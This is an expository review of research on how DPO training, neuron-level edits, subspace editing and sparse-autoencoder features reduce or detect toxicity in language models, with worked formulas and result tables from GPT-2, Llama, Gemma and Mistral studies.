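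Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally. For the rejected ones, a method called PPLM shifted GPT-2's activations towards text that the toxicity probe would flag. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text that the same probe had helped to produce, which makes it less surprising that the probe's direction captures much of what DPO changed.

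Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke especially toxic text. The average Perspective score of the continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although the weights had barely changed. The toxic neurons still had the same value vectors but activated less. Lee and colleagues traced this to tiny changes in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. Many of those earlier neurons have slightly negative activations, which GPT-2's activation function (GeLU) allows, so changing their value vectors in one direction shifted the residual stream in the opposite direction.

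Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten after DPO raised toxicity back up to 0.458, confirming that the neurons were still usable. On this account, DPO's changes are spread over the whole network, but they work by keeping the activations of a small set of toxic neurons low.

In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) objected that multiplying by ten drives the neurons far beyond their original activity, which would add toxicity regardless of how DPO had removed it. They also found that zeroing the top 100 toxic neurons in the original model lowered the toxicity score only to 0.403, and zeroing the top 1,000 left it at 0.436. The larger set did worse because many of its neurons have slightly negative activations that push the stream away from toxicity, and zeroing them removes that push. Zeroing only neurons with positive activations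 lowered the score to 0.320 with 1,000 neurons and 0.319 with 2,000, still well above the 0.208 that DPO achieved. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to about 30.

### Patching 256 neurons in four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the test on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They used the same 1,199 prompts, had each model write 20 tokens by always choosing the most probable next token, and scored the text with Detoxify. They also trained a new probe for each model, with accuracies of 91 to 96 percent. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most of Jigsaw's comments are not toxic.

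To find each neuron's part in the change, they measured how much it writes along the probe direction before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's average activation over all prompts and generated tokens, and $v_i$ is its value vector. If $v_i$ has a component of 0.3 along the probe direction and the neuron's average activation drops from 2 to 1.5, its contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.45, so $\Delta_i = 0.15$. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron now writes less toxicity, at least as measured by the probe.

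The formula describes activity inside the model, so Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test how that activity affects the generated text. They fixed chosen neurons in the original model at their average activations from the DPO-trained model, then scored the toxicity of the new continuations. If DPO worked only by reducing the activations of the most toxic neurons, patching those neurons would reproduce its full effect.

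They patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with each probe, twice Lee and colleagues' number, to allow for the larger models. In GPT-2 Medium the score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO training lowered it to 0.210, so the share of DPO's effect is

$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} = 23.9\%$$

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
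| MLP neurons in the model | 98,304 | 458,752 | 239,616 | 458,752 |
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after patching 256 neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

An appendix to the study gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its share to 18.2 percent. The drops for Llama and Gemma are only 0.008 and 0.006, so they might not differ reliably from zero.

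Toxic neurons accounted for even less of DPO's effect under a stricter definition. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the ten vocabulary tokens closest to each neuron's value vector, and kept a neuron only if those tokens included a toxic word. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which accounted for 19.7 percent of the effect. In the other models it left between 3 and 14 neurons, which accounted for less than 2 percent.

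These results rule out the simple version of the earlier explanation, in which DPO works almost entirely through a small set of toxic neurons. But the 256 neurons matter much more than the average neuron. They make up 0.26 percent of GPT-2 Medium's MLP neurons and account for 24 percent of the effect, a ratio of about 90 to 1. The ratio is nearly 300 to 1 in Mistral, and even in Gemma it is over 20 to 1.

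### Why earlier versions reported 31.8 and 4.9 percent

Yang and colleagues have published quite different figures for GPT-2 Medium. In their 2024 study, they reported that "dampened toxic neurons" accounted for 31.8 percent of the reduction in toxicity, but in another version they reported 4.9 percent. The figures differ because the team changed both the set of neurons and the measure.

The 31.8 percent comes from the thousands of neurons whose value vectors point even slightly towards toxicity and whose positive activations fell during DPO. The 4.9 percent comes from only the 36 such neurons among the 128 most closely aligned with the probe. Both figures are shares of the fall in projection onto the probe direction, calculated as the sum of all positive $\Delta_i$. The 2025 percentages are instead shares of the fall in the text's toxicity score.

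| Neurons in GPT-2 Medium | Measure | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 36 dampened neurons among the top 128 | Fall in projection | 4.9% |
| All dampened toxicity-aligned neurons | Fall in projection | 31.8% |
| All dampened toxicity-aligned neurons | Fall in Perspective score after patching | 48% |
| Top 256 toxicity-aligned neurons | Fall in Detoxify score after patching | 23.9% |

The 48 percent follows from the study's raw scores: patching took toxicity from 0.453 to 0.335, and DPO took it to 0.208.

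The share of DPO's effect that comes from the dampened toxic neurons also depends on which total we use. The neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO lowered the projection by 48.0 altogether, but other neurons wrote more and cancelled most of this, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The dampened toxic neurons contributed about 15.3, which is 31.8 percent of the reduction before cancellation but more than twice the net reduction.

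Percentages from patching don't add up either. The 2024 study split the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups. Patching each group separately lowered the toxicity score by a total of 0.199, but patching all four at once lowered it by 0.339. The effect of patching one set therefore depends on what else has changed. Restoring the top 256 neurons to their original activations in a DPO-trained model might give a much larger share than 23.9 percent, for the same reason that a set's faithfulness and completeness can differ.

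### Four groups of neurons

In the 2025 study, Yang and colleagues defined the four groups by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative. The table shows the share of toxicity-reducing neurons in each group.

| Group | Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
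|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| TN | Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation involves only the TP group. An AN neuron also adds a little toxicity to the stream, because its value vector points away from toxicity and its activation is negative. Moving that activation closer to zero reduces the toxicity it adds. Such neurons are common in GPT-2 Medium because 87 percent of its MLP neurons have negative average activations, compared with about half in the three newer models.

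When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups together, toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.138 in Mistral, lower than after DPO. In Llama (0.278) and Gemma (0.260), it stayed slightly above the DPO score. When they patched the neurons that had moved the other way, toxicity rose in all four models, so the direction of the shifts matters, and the drop didn't come just from the disruption of fixing half of a model's neurons at constant values. Patching the four groups could beat DPO because it included the shifts that reduced the projection and left out the ones that raised it.

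However, the groups don't show that there are four specialised mechanisms, because any neuron that reduces the projection must fall into one of them if its value vector stays nearly the same and its average activation isn't exactly zero. Random shifts would also produce all four groups, and in a model with equal numbers of positive and negative activations, the groups would be about equal in size, as in Llama.

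Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as "largely random", and their other measurements also suggest that most of them are. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons reduced their toxicity projection, and the rest increased it. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in every model. DPO changed a huge number of neurons slightly, and these shifts mostly cancelled out. Toxicity fell because the reductions modestly outweighed the increases. The shifts are therefore weak evidence that most of these neurons had anything to do with toxicity before DPO.

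### Shifting 55 percent of neurons by 1 percent

If small shifts across many neurons can reduce toxicity, it should be possible to choose the shifts directly, without training. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the activations of about 55 percent of each model's MLP neurons by 1 percent, starting with the neurons most aligned with the probe. They shrank the activations of neurons that add to the toxicity projection (TP and AN) and enlarged those of neurons that subtract from it (TN and AP).

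Neuron $i$ contributes $c_i = m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)/\lVert w \rVert$ to the projection. Multiplying a positive contribution by 0.99, or a negative one by 1.01, always lowers it by $0.01\,|c_i|$. Ignoring knock-on effects in later layers, the edited set $S$ therefore changes the total by

$$-0.01 \sum_{i \in S} |c_i|$$

DPO's shifts mostly cancel, whereas these all push the same way, which is why such small changes can have a large effect.

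The edit lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. These scores match DPO's in Llama and are lower than DPO's in the other three models. Perplexity barely changed, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than they did after DPO. In Llama, the F1 score for word overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the edit and to 0.221 after DPO.

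The formula is only part of the explanation. It predicts that a larger shift will reduce toxicity more, but when Yang and colleagues shifted 50 percent of neurons by 5 percent, toxicity was higher than with the smaller edit in all four models.

The method also works without a trained probe. Yang and colleagues built a toxicity direction by averaging the vocabulary vectors of a few swearwords and subtracting the average for words such as "hello", "thanks" and "friend". Shifting 60 percent of neurons by 1 percent using this direction brought toxicity to between 0.162 and 0.258. A direction made from so few words contains no information about which neurons the model uses for toxicity. The result shows that slightly adjusting half the neurons can push the residual stream away from toxic words, but it doesn't show that half the neurons store toxicity.

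### Where fine-tuning acts and where toxicity is stored

Suppose a model produced toxic text through a single neuron, and DPO prevented this by slightly adjusting 50,000 neurons in earlier layers so that the toxic one no longer activated. The weights would have changed almost everywhere, although the behaviour depended on one neuron. DPO tends to make widespread changes anyway, because it can adjust every weight and the model is penalised for departing from the original model's predictions. Both research teams suspect that this penalty encourages many small changes.

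Patching is better evidence than comparing weights. In the example, patching the single toxic neuron would reproduce all of DPO's effect, but patching 256 neurons in the real models reproduced far less of it. This result doesn't show what the other neurons do. Some may represent toxicity, while others may make polite continuations more likely or help the model change the subject.

The clearest reason for caution about neuron counts is that both studies reduced toxicity by intervening on a single direction. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, and toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, which is 85 percent of the reduction from DPO. In the 2025 study, the same kind of subtraction gave 70 percent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 63 percent in Llama, 94 percent in Gemma and 50 percent in Mistral. So depending on the method, reducing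 toxicity in the same model can involve more than half of its neurons or a single direction. These results are compatible because a direction can combine thousands of neurons.

Subtracting a direction doesn't reveal where toxicity is stored either. In GPT-2 Medium, the words closest to the probe direction are mostly swearwords, and subtracting it at the last layer makes those words less probable regardless of how the model computed them. Automatic classifiers react strongly to swearing, so the scores may improve more than the text does. For example, after Lee and colleagues subtracted the value vector of one toxic neuron, GPT-2 continued the prompt "You are such a piece of" with "work", which is still an insult, instead of a swearword.

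### Toxicity as a subspace

A single direction may also be too simple, because threats, swearing and sexual remarks have little in common except that they are all labelled toxic. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), by Uppaal and colleagues, introduces ProFS, which finds a subspace, formed by several directions, that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text and edits the model's weights to remove it. ProFS needed as few as 50 examples to reduce toxicity substantially, and it was almost always more effective than DPO.

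The main difficulty is removing only toxicity. Some of the strongest directions in a model's activations represent general context that all text shares, and Uppaal and colleagues found that including these directions in the edit can badly damage the model. They avoid this by centring the data (subtracting an average) before looking for toxic directions.

Yang and colleagues tried to use a subspace to analyse neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They took the 128 most toxic value vectors and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that best summarise a set of vectors. The first direction corresponds to strong swearwords, the second to milder insults and the third to sexual terms. This supports the idea that toxicity has several parts, at least in the words the model produces.

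However, Yang and colleagues couldn't sort neurons into groups this way, because 74.7 percent of all value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of the three directions and away from it on another. After DPO, 74.3 percent of neurons had become less toxic on one direction and more toxic on another. They took this as a reason to go back to a single probe.

If a neuron's three signs were independent coin flips, all three would agree 25 percent of the time, so 75 percent of neurons would have conflicting signs. The observed figures are almost exactly that, which suggests that most neurons align with the toxic subspace by chance. This is a problem for the single-probe analysis too, because a neuron unrelated to toxicity still points slightly towards or away from the probe, and the four-group scheme classifies it as toxic or anti-toxic accordingly.

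### Neurons that recognise toxic text

We can avoid DPO by measuring how well each neuron distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through a range of models and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. They measured responses before the nonlinearity and included every linear layer outside the attention blocks, so some of their "neurons" are MLP outputs. They calculated each neuron's AUROC, which is the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random non-toxic one. This is the AUC of the previous section, where 0.5 is chance.

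Suau and colleagues called the neurons with the highest AUROC "experts" and tested whether weakening them makes the generated text less toxic. In MPT-7B, setting a small number of experts to zero reduced toxicity slightly, but beyond about 2,000 both toxicity and perplexity got worse. Halving the experts' activations worked better, and could be done for up to about 4,000 of them. The best combination of settings made the text 2.3 times less toxic and raised perplexity by 0.92. Halving the activations of random sets of neurons left toxicity almost unchanged. This comparison is good evidence that a few thousand neurons that detect toxic text also help to produce it.

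The ideal number of experts differs between models, so Suau and colleagues developed a method called AURA, which doesn't require a choice. It multiplies the activation of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

$$s = 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC})$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90 percent of its activation, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20 percent. In the previous section's 100-neuron example, every neuron would have an AUROC of 0.61 and keep 78 percent.

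AURA reduced the toxicity of generated text by a factor of 2.2 in Mistral 7B, 2.1 in Falcon-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Setting a well-chosen number of expert neurons to zero worked better than AURA in Mistral 7B (a factor of 3.7) and Llama 2 (2.9), though Llama 2 then lost about 4 points on tests of common sense. Suau and colleagues note that these two models, unlike the others they tested, use gated MLPs, and leave open how this affects the intervention. AURA also failed against some prompts that told a model to be unethical and foolish, probably because Jigsaw's toxicity label doesn't cover those qualities.

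### Detecting toxicity and generating it

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* that AURA's definition of an expert is far too loose. In Llama 3.1, 18.6 percent of neurons have an AUROC above 0.5, but only 7.1 percent are above 0.55. In Mistral, the share drops from 23.0 to 9.5 percent. They conclude that most so-called experts are little better than random classifiers and that single neurons are unreliable detectors of toxicity.

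However, a neuron that detects toxicity only weakly is not necessarily doing so by chance. Suau and colleagues tested neurons on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. With a sample of that size, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard error of about 0.014, so it would exceed 0.55 by luck only about 3 times in 10,000. We would also expect thousands of neurons to score slightly above chance if a model spread toxicity across many of them, as in the 100-neuron example.

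The 0.5 cut-off also excludes neurons that respond less strongly to toxic comments. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.3 separates toxic from non-toxic comments as well as one with 0.7, but AURA does not modify it. Most neurons in these models seem to respond this way. If activations were unrelated to toxicity, half of the neurons would be above 0.5, but fewer than a quarter are. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with toxicity. For instance, if toxic comments tend to be shorter, a neuron has fewer tokens on which to reach a high maximum.

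Shaik and colleagues' more important criticism is that AURA selects neurons for detecting toxicity and then weakens them in order to stop the model generating it. A model needs to recognise an insult to respond to it sensibly, so weakening its detectors could do harm. Their alternative, EigenShift, changes only the output matrix $W$, which converts the final residual stream into a score for each word. They use SVD to write it as

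$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the residual stream, the matching number in $\Sigma$ is its strength, and the matching column of $U$ determines which words it makes more probable. Shaik and colleagues generate text with the model, use a classifier to mark toxic words, and record the residual stream just before each word. They then find the directions most active before toxic words and reduce their strength. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, their suggested thresholds would select about 4 to 410 directions.

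In Llama 2, EigenShift reduced the share of toxic continuations from 11.1 to 4.7 percent and raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.8. AURA reduced the toxic share to 3.6 percent but raised perplexity to 19.3. In Mistral, toxicity was 4.7 percent with EigenShift, at a perplexity of 9.9, and 6.8 percent with AURA, at a perplexity of 8.3. The Llama 2 comparison is doubtful because when Suau and colleagues applied AURA to Llama 2 themselves, perplexity rose only from 6.0 to 8.0.

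EigenShift changes only the last step before the model outputs a word, so it would leave detection intact even if detection and generation shared a subspace. Intact detection is therefore not evidence for Shaik and colleagues' claim that the two use separate subspaces. Antverg and Belinkov provide better evidence for a general distinction between the two roles, having found that the best dimensions for a probe are often not the best for changing predictions. The roles must still overlap to some extent, since halving the activations of the best detectors in MPT-7B made its text less toxic, while halving those of random neurons did not. Neither experiment measures the size of that overlap, and ranking neurons by AUROC can't measure it either, because AUROC scores them only on text the model reads.

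## How many sparse features does it take to recognise toxicity?

In Llama 3 8B, the best single feature of an ordinary SAE classifies 69 to 79 percent of texts correctly as toxic or non-toxic, depending on the SAE, while guessing would get 50 percent. Higher accuracy takes more features, often dozens, which suggests that these SAEs don't give every concept its own feature.

The single-feature figures come from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a score for how far one feature alone represents a concept, and a way to train an SAE with labelled examples so that a feature chosen in advance represents toxicity.

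### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

To calculate the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model and the SAE and records the feature activations. The researcher then trains a decision tree, a classifier that checks at each step whether one feature's activation is above a threshold.

At each step, the tree picks the feature and threshold that split the texts into the two least mixed groups. The measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which for two classes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of toxic texts in a group. Suppose 50 of 100 texts are toxic, and a feature is above its threshold on 40 of the toxic texts and 10 of the non-toxic texts. Each group is then 80 percent one class, so the impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and this one split classifies 80 percent of the texts correctly.

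The feature capacity, $a_0$, is the accuracy of the tree's first question. It measures how well the best single feature recognises the concept.

The researcher next deletes that feature, trains a new tree on the rest, and records the accuracy of its first question. After $p$ deletions this accuracy is $a_p$, and the local score is

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p = 2\,(a_0 - a_p)$$

If the concept is in only one feature, removing that feature lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5, and the factor of 2 turns this drop into a score of 1. If another feature works just as well, the score is 0. This is the remove-and-retrain test described earlier, usually with only one feature removed.

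For the global score, the researcher goes back to the first tree and lets it use more features. If $c_i$ is the accuracy with $i$ features and $n$ is the number that brings accuracy close to 1, then

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

The sum divided by $n$ is the average improvement over the best feature. A perfect feature leaves nothing to improve, so its global score is 1. The overall score for one concept is the capacity multiplied by the average of the other two:

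$$\text{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\text{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p + \text{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2}$$

As an illustration, Härle and colleagues scored a publicly available SAE for Llama 3 8B. Its capacity was 0.75 and its local score 0.10, which means that deleting the best feature lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points, to 70 percent. The global score was 0.79, so further features raised accuracy by 21 points on average. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

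$$0.75 \times \frac{0.10 + 0.79}{2} \approx 0.33$$

The published score is 0.34. It differs slightly because it averages the separate scores for three kinds of concept (toxicity, Shakespearean style and private information), while the score calculated here uses inputs already averaged across them.

### What a score of one third means

An FMS of 0.34 is less than a third of the way to a perfect feature, because an SAE with no information about a concept already scores 0.25. Such an SAE has a capacity of 0.5, because its best feature does no better than chance. Its local score is 0, but its global score is 1, because adding more features never improves on the first one. Its FMS is therefore $0.5 \times (0+1)/2 = 0.25$.

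The example of toxicity spread evenly over 100 neurons does even worse. Härle and colleagues describe a version of their score that uses linear classifiers instead of trees, which suits this example because a linear classifier can add up the activations of many neurons. The table compares the example, before and after rotating its axes, with the real SAE.

| | Capacity | Local | Global | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
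| Concept spread evenly over 100 neurons | 0.58 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| No information about the concept | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Public Llama 3 SAE, average of three kinds of concept | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| The same 100 neurons after rotation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.96 |

A low FMS can therefore mean that a concept is spread out or that it is missing, and only the separate components show which.

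The global score also doesn't show how many features a concept is spread across, because a concept in two features can have the same score as a concept in a hundred. Suppose the best feature for a concept is right 75 percent of the time and adding a second feature brings accuracy to 100 percent. The gains over the best feature alone are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the global score is 0.875. If accuracy instead climbs from 75 to 100 percent in equal steps over 100 features, the average gain is again 0.125 and the global score is the same.

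Averaging the local and global scores also hides very low local scores. In an appendix, Härle and colleagues try the harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever either score is. This lowers one SAE's toxicity score from 0.26 to 0.01. They prefer the ordinary average because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to noise near zero, and because they regard the two scores as complementary. But the harmonic mean has the advantage of giving a score of 0 to an SAE with no information.

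Other papers measure monosemanticity differently. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compare how a unit's activations are distributed across concepts (see the next section). *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no concept labels. The FMS relies on labels, so any flaw in the toxicity labels affects it.

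### Adding and removing toxicity features

For toxicity, Härle and colleagues split texts from RealToxicityPrompts at a toxicity score of 0.5. They report results for four SAEs for Llama 3 8B. They trained the first, an ordinary SAE, on the toxicity dataset, and the second, a "guided" SAE, on the same data with the labels as an extra training signal. The third is the public SAE from the illustration, which its developers trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text without concept labels. The fourth is the same public SAE after extra training with toxicity labels.

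| SAE | Best feature | After deleting it | After deleting the top five | Global score | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, toxicity data only | 69% | 69% | 61.5% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Guided, toxicity data only | 78% | 71% | 64.5% | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary, general text | 79% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| General text, then guided | 83% | 66.5% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The accuracies after deletion follow from the published local scores, so rounding could put them off by almost a percentage point.

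In the first SAE, deleting the best toxicity feature has no measurable effect because another feature is equally good. Even after the top five are deleted, the next feature is right more than 60 percent of the time. All four SAEs contain many features that detect toxicity weakly, much like the neurons in the 100-neuron example. When Härle and colleagues kept deleting features, accuracy fell slowly to 50 percent. They attribute the slow decline to correlated features, such as several that respond to words typical of toxic text.

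The public SAE was trained without toxicity labels, yet surprisingly its best feature matches that of the guided SAE trained only on toxicity data, and its FMS is higher. The comparison is loose because the two SAEs differ in width as well as training data. Still, it suggests that the ordinary SAE in the first row of the table is a weak baseline, so that row probably understates what ordinary SAEs can do. That SAE has only 24,576 features, and up to 2,048 of them are active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in the much wider SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

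Härle and colleagues found that, on average across all the concepts they tested, the ordinary SAE needed 41 features to match the accuracy of one guided feature. For usernames, telephone numbers and IP addresses, it needed more than 750.

These counts are hard to compare with those from sparse probes, which also use only a few chosen dimensions but add them up. A decision tree instead tests one feature at a time, and each further test applies only to the texts that reached that branch, so a tree needs many tests to combine many weak features. The count is also of tests, or nodes, which can exceed the number of distinct features because a tree can test the same feature twice with different thresholds. Accuracy deep in a tree is weaker evidence than accuracy at the first test, since a deep enough tree can fit its training texts almost perfectly by dividing them into tiny groups.

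In an example from the appendices, the guided SAE's best toxicity feature is active throughout a set of toxic sentences. The second-best is active only on swearwords and similar terms, but still recognises most of the sentences as toxic. A feature, like a neuron, can therefore score well on a toxicity dataset by detecting profanity. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is harder to isolate than their other concepts because it has parts such as hate speech and profanity, and that labelling those parts separately might produce cleaner features.

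Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Less is Enough* that detecting toxicity involves a set of features. They have a language model pick out the SAE features relevant to the task, find those that never activate on an existing training set, and generate new examples to activate them.

### Guided sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE learns whatever features help it copy activations, so nothing guarantees that one of them will correspond to toxicity. The guided version (G-SAE) reserves a feature for each labelled concept before training starts. With $C$ concepts, it adds this term to the loss:

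$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big(y_i \log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, from 0 to 1, and $f_i$ is the activation of the feature reserved for that concept. The SAE uses a sigmoid to keep activations between 0 and 1. The term is small only when the toxicity feature is close to 1 on toxic text and close to 0 on harmless text. The total loss is the reconstruction error plus this term. The other features have no labels and are trained as usual.

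Training works token by token, but the toxicity labels apply to whole texts, so Härle and colleagues labelled every token in a toxic text "toxic", including words like "the". They expect the effect of such words to cancel out over a large dataset, because these words are about as common in harmless text.

Their method grew out of *SCAR* ("sparse conditioned autoencoder"; Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which reserved a single feature for toxicity in an SAE trained on the MLP outputs of layer 25. A decision tree needed up to 98 percent fewer nodes with this guided SAE than with an ordinary one to reach 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The toxicity feature also worked on ToxicChat, a dataset of user messages to chatbots, which the SAE had not seen in training.

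G-SAE extended this to 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information. For each concept, the tree split first on the reserved feature. The researchers also used a rank correlation to measure how well single features separate texts with a concept from texts without it. The correlation averaged 0.59 for guided features and 0.18 for ordinary ones, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.59.

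The same feature can steer the model. Each feature has a decoder direction $d$, and Härle and colleagues add a multiple of it to the residual stream $x$ while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}\,d$$

The fraction scales $d$ to the length of $x$, so the setting used to reduce toxicity, $\alpha = -0.4$, subtracts a vector 40 percent as long as the residual stream. Each output's score is the average of its non-toxicity (1 minus the Perspective score) and a language model's rating of its grammar and coherence. Llama 3 8B scored 0.89 without steering, 0.95 with the ordinary SAE's toxicity feature and 0.98 with the guided one. DiffVec, which builds a steering vector from labelled examples without an SAE, scored 0.97.

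Guided training helps steering, but on toxicity a much simpler method does nearly as well, though G-SAE had a clearer advantage when a language model judged the outputs in pairs. The ordinary feature's 0.95 shows that its direction is good enough to make the model's output less toxic, even though the feature recognises toxic text only 69 percent of the time and deleting it does not hurt the tree's performance.

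SCAR had suggested otherwise, because steering with an ordinary SAE lowered toxicity scores by making the model repeat single characters, which Perspective rates as harmless. SCAR replaced the MLP output with the SAE's edited reconstruction, whereas G-SAE only adds a vector to the model's activations, so the steering method rather than the features may explain the difference.

### Whether supervision finds a compact representation or builds one

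The language model doesn't change while an SAE trains, so any direction the guided feature detects must already carry information about toxicity. But this is a weak condition, because a supervised method can nearly always find some direction that works as a detector, even for a concept spread evenly over 100 neurons.

The guided feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a sigmoid, and its loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ compares the result with the label. Without the reconstruction term and the rule that keeps only the strongest features, this would be ordinary logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe. The guided feature is therefore close to a toxicity probe built into an SAE. The decision trees unsurprisingly choose it first, since they select the feature that best predicts the same labels.

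The deletion results suggest that the supervision didn't gather toxicity into that one feature. With its reserved feature deleted, the guided SAE still had a feature that classified 71 percent of texts correctly, slightly better than the best feature of the ordinary SAE trained on the same data. The results were similar for the other concepts. For Shakespearean style, the best remaining feature was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary SAE's best. For private information, the figures were about 71.5 and 71 percent. The guided SAEs got higher local scores because they had gained one very good feature, but their other features seem to carry as much information about the concept as those of the ordinary SAEs.

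For toxicity, then, supervision mostly built a compact detector on top of a distributed set of features. The public SAE is better evidence that a compact representation already existed, because it was trained only to compress activations, without toxicity labels, and still learned a feature that is right 79 percent of the time. Supervised training then added 4 points.

However, even an unsupervised feature may not be one of the model's own units. Härle and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs tend to learn different features even when their data, architecture and layer are identical. A toxicity feature that appeared in every such SAE would be stronger evidence of a unit in the model than a good one found in only one.

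### Few-feature probes and dense probes

The FMS compares features within an SAE, so it doesn't show whether a handful of sparse features recognises a concept better than all the model's dense dimensions together. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including detecting toxic chat messages and hate speech.

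They used the last token's activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the sparse probes, they ran these activations through a public SAE, kept the $k$ features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features, and $k$ was usually 16 or 128. They trained the competing probes on the dense activations, using logistic regression and four other standard methods.

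On almost every task, accuracy rose steadily as $k$ increased, and only some tasks showed a sudden jump at a particular $k$. If a concept occupied exactly five features, accuracy should climb until $k = 5$ and then level off. Most tasks showed no such point, so there was no natural cutoff for the number of features a concept needs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse probes are worth having by simulating a practitioner who trains several probes and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When they added sparse probes to the options, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly.

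The researchers hadn't expected sparse probes to outperform dense ones when clean data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. They hoped that a few meaningful features would help when training data was poor. A dense probe can fit accidental patterns in a small dataset, and restricting a probe to 16 interpretable features should make this less likely. They repeated the tests with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the labels randomly flipped. Sparse probes gave no average advantage in any of these conditions.

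Their results for a hate-speech dataset are the closest to toxicity:

| Probe on hate speech | AUC |
|---|---|
| 128 sparse features, last token | 0.66–0.67 |
| All dense dimensions, last token | 0.72 |
| 128 sparse features, highest activation on any token | 0.79 |
| All dense dimensions, learned weighting of tokens | 0.81 |

On the last token alone, even 128 sparse features do worse than the dense probe. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text helps a great deal, presumably because a slur can occur well before the last token. At that stage the sparse probe looks better than the dense one, but only the sparse probe has had the benefit of the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the dense probe access to every token as well. If row $t$ of $X$ holds the activations for token $t$, this probe calculates

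$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(X_t \cdot q)\,(X_t \cdot v)$$

where $v$ measures how hateful each token looks and $q$ decides how much weight it gets. With this addition the dense probe moves back into the lead.

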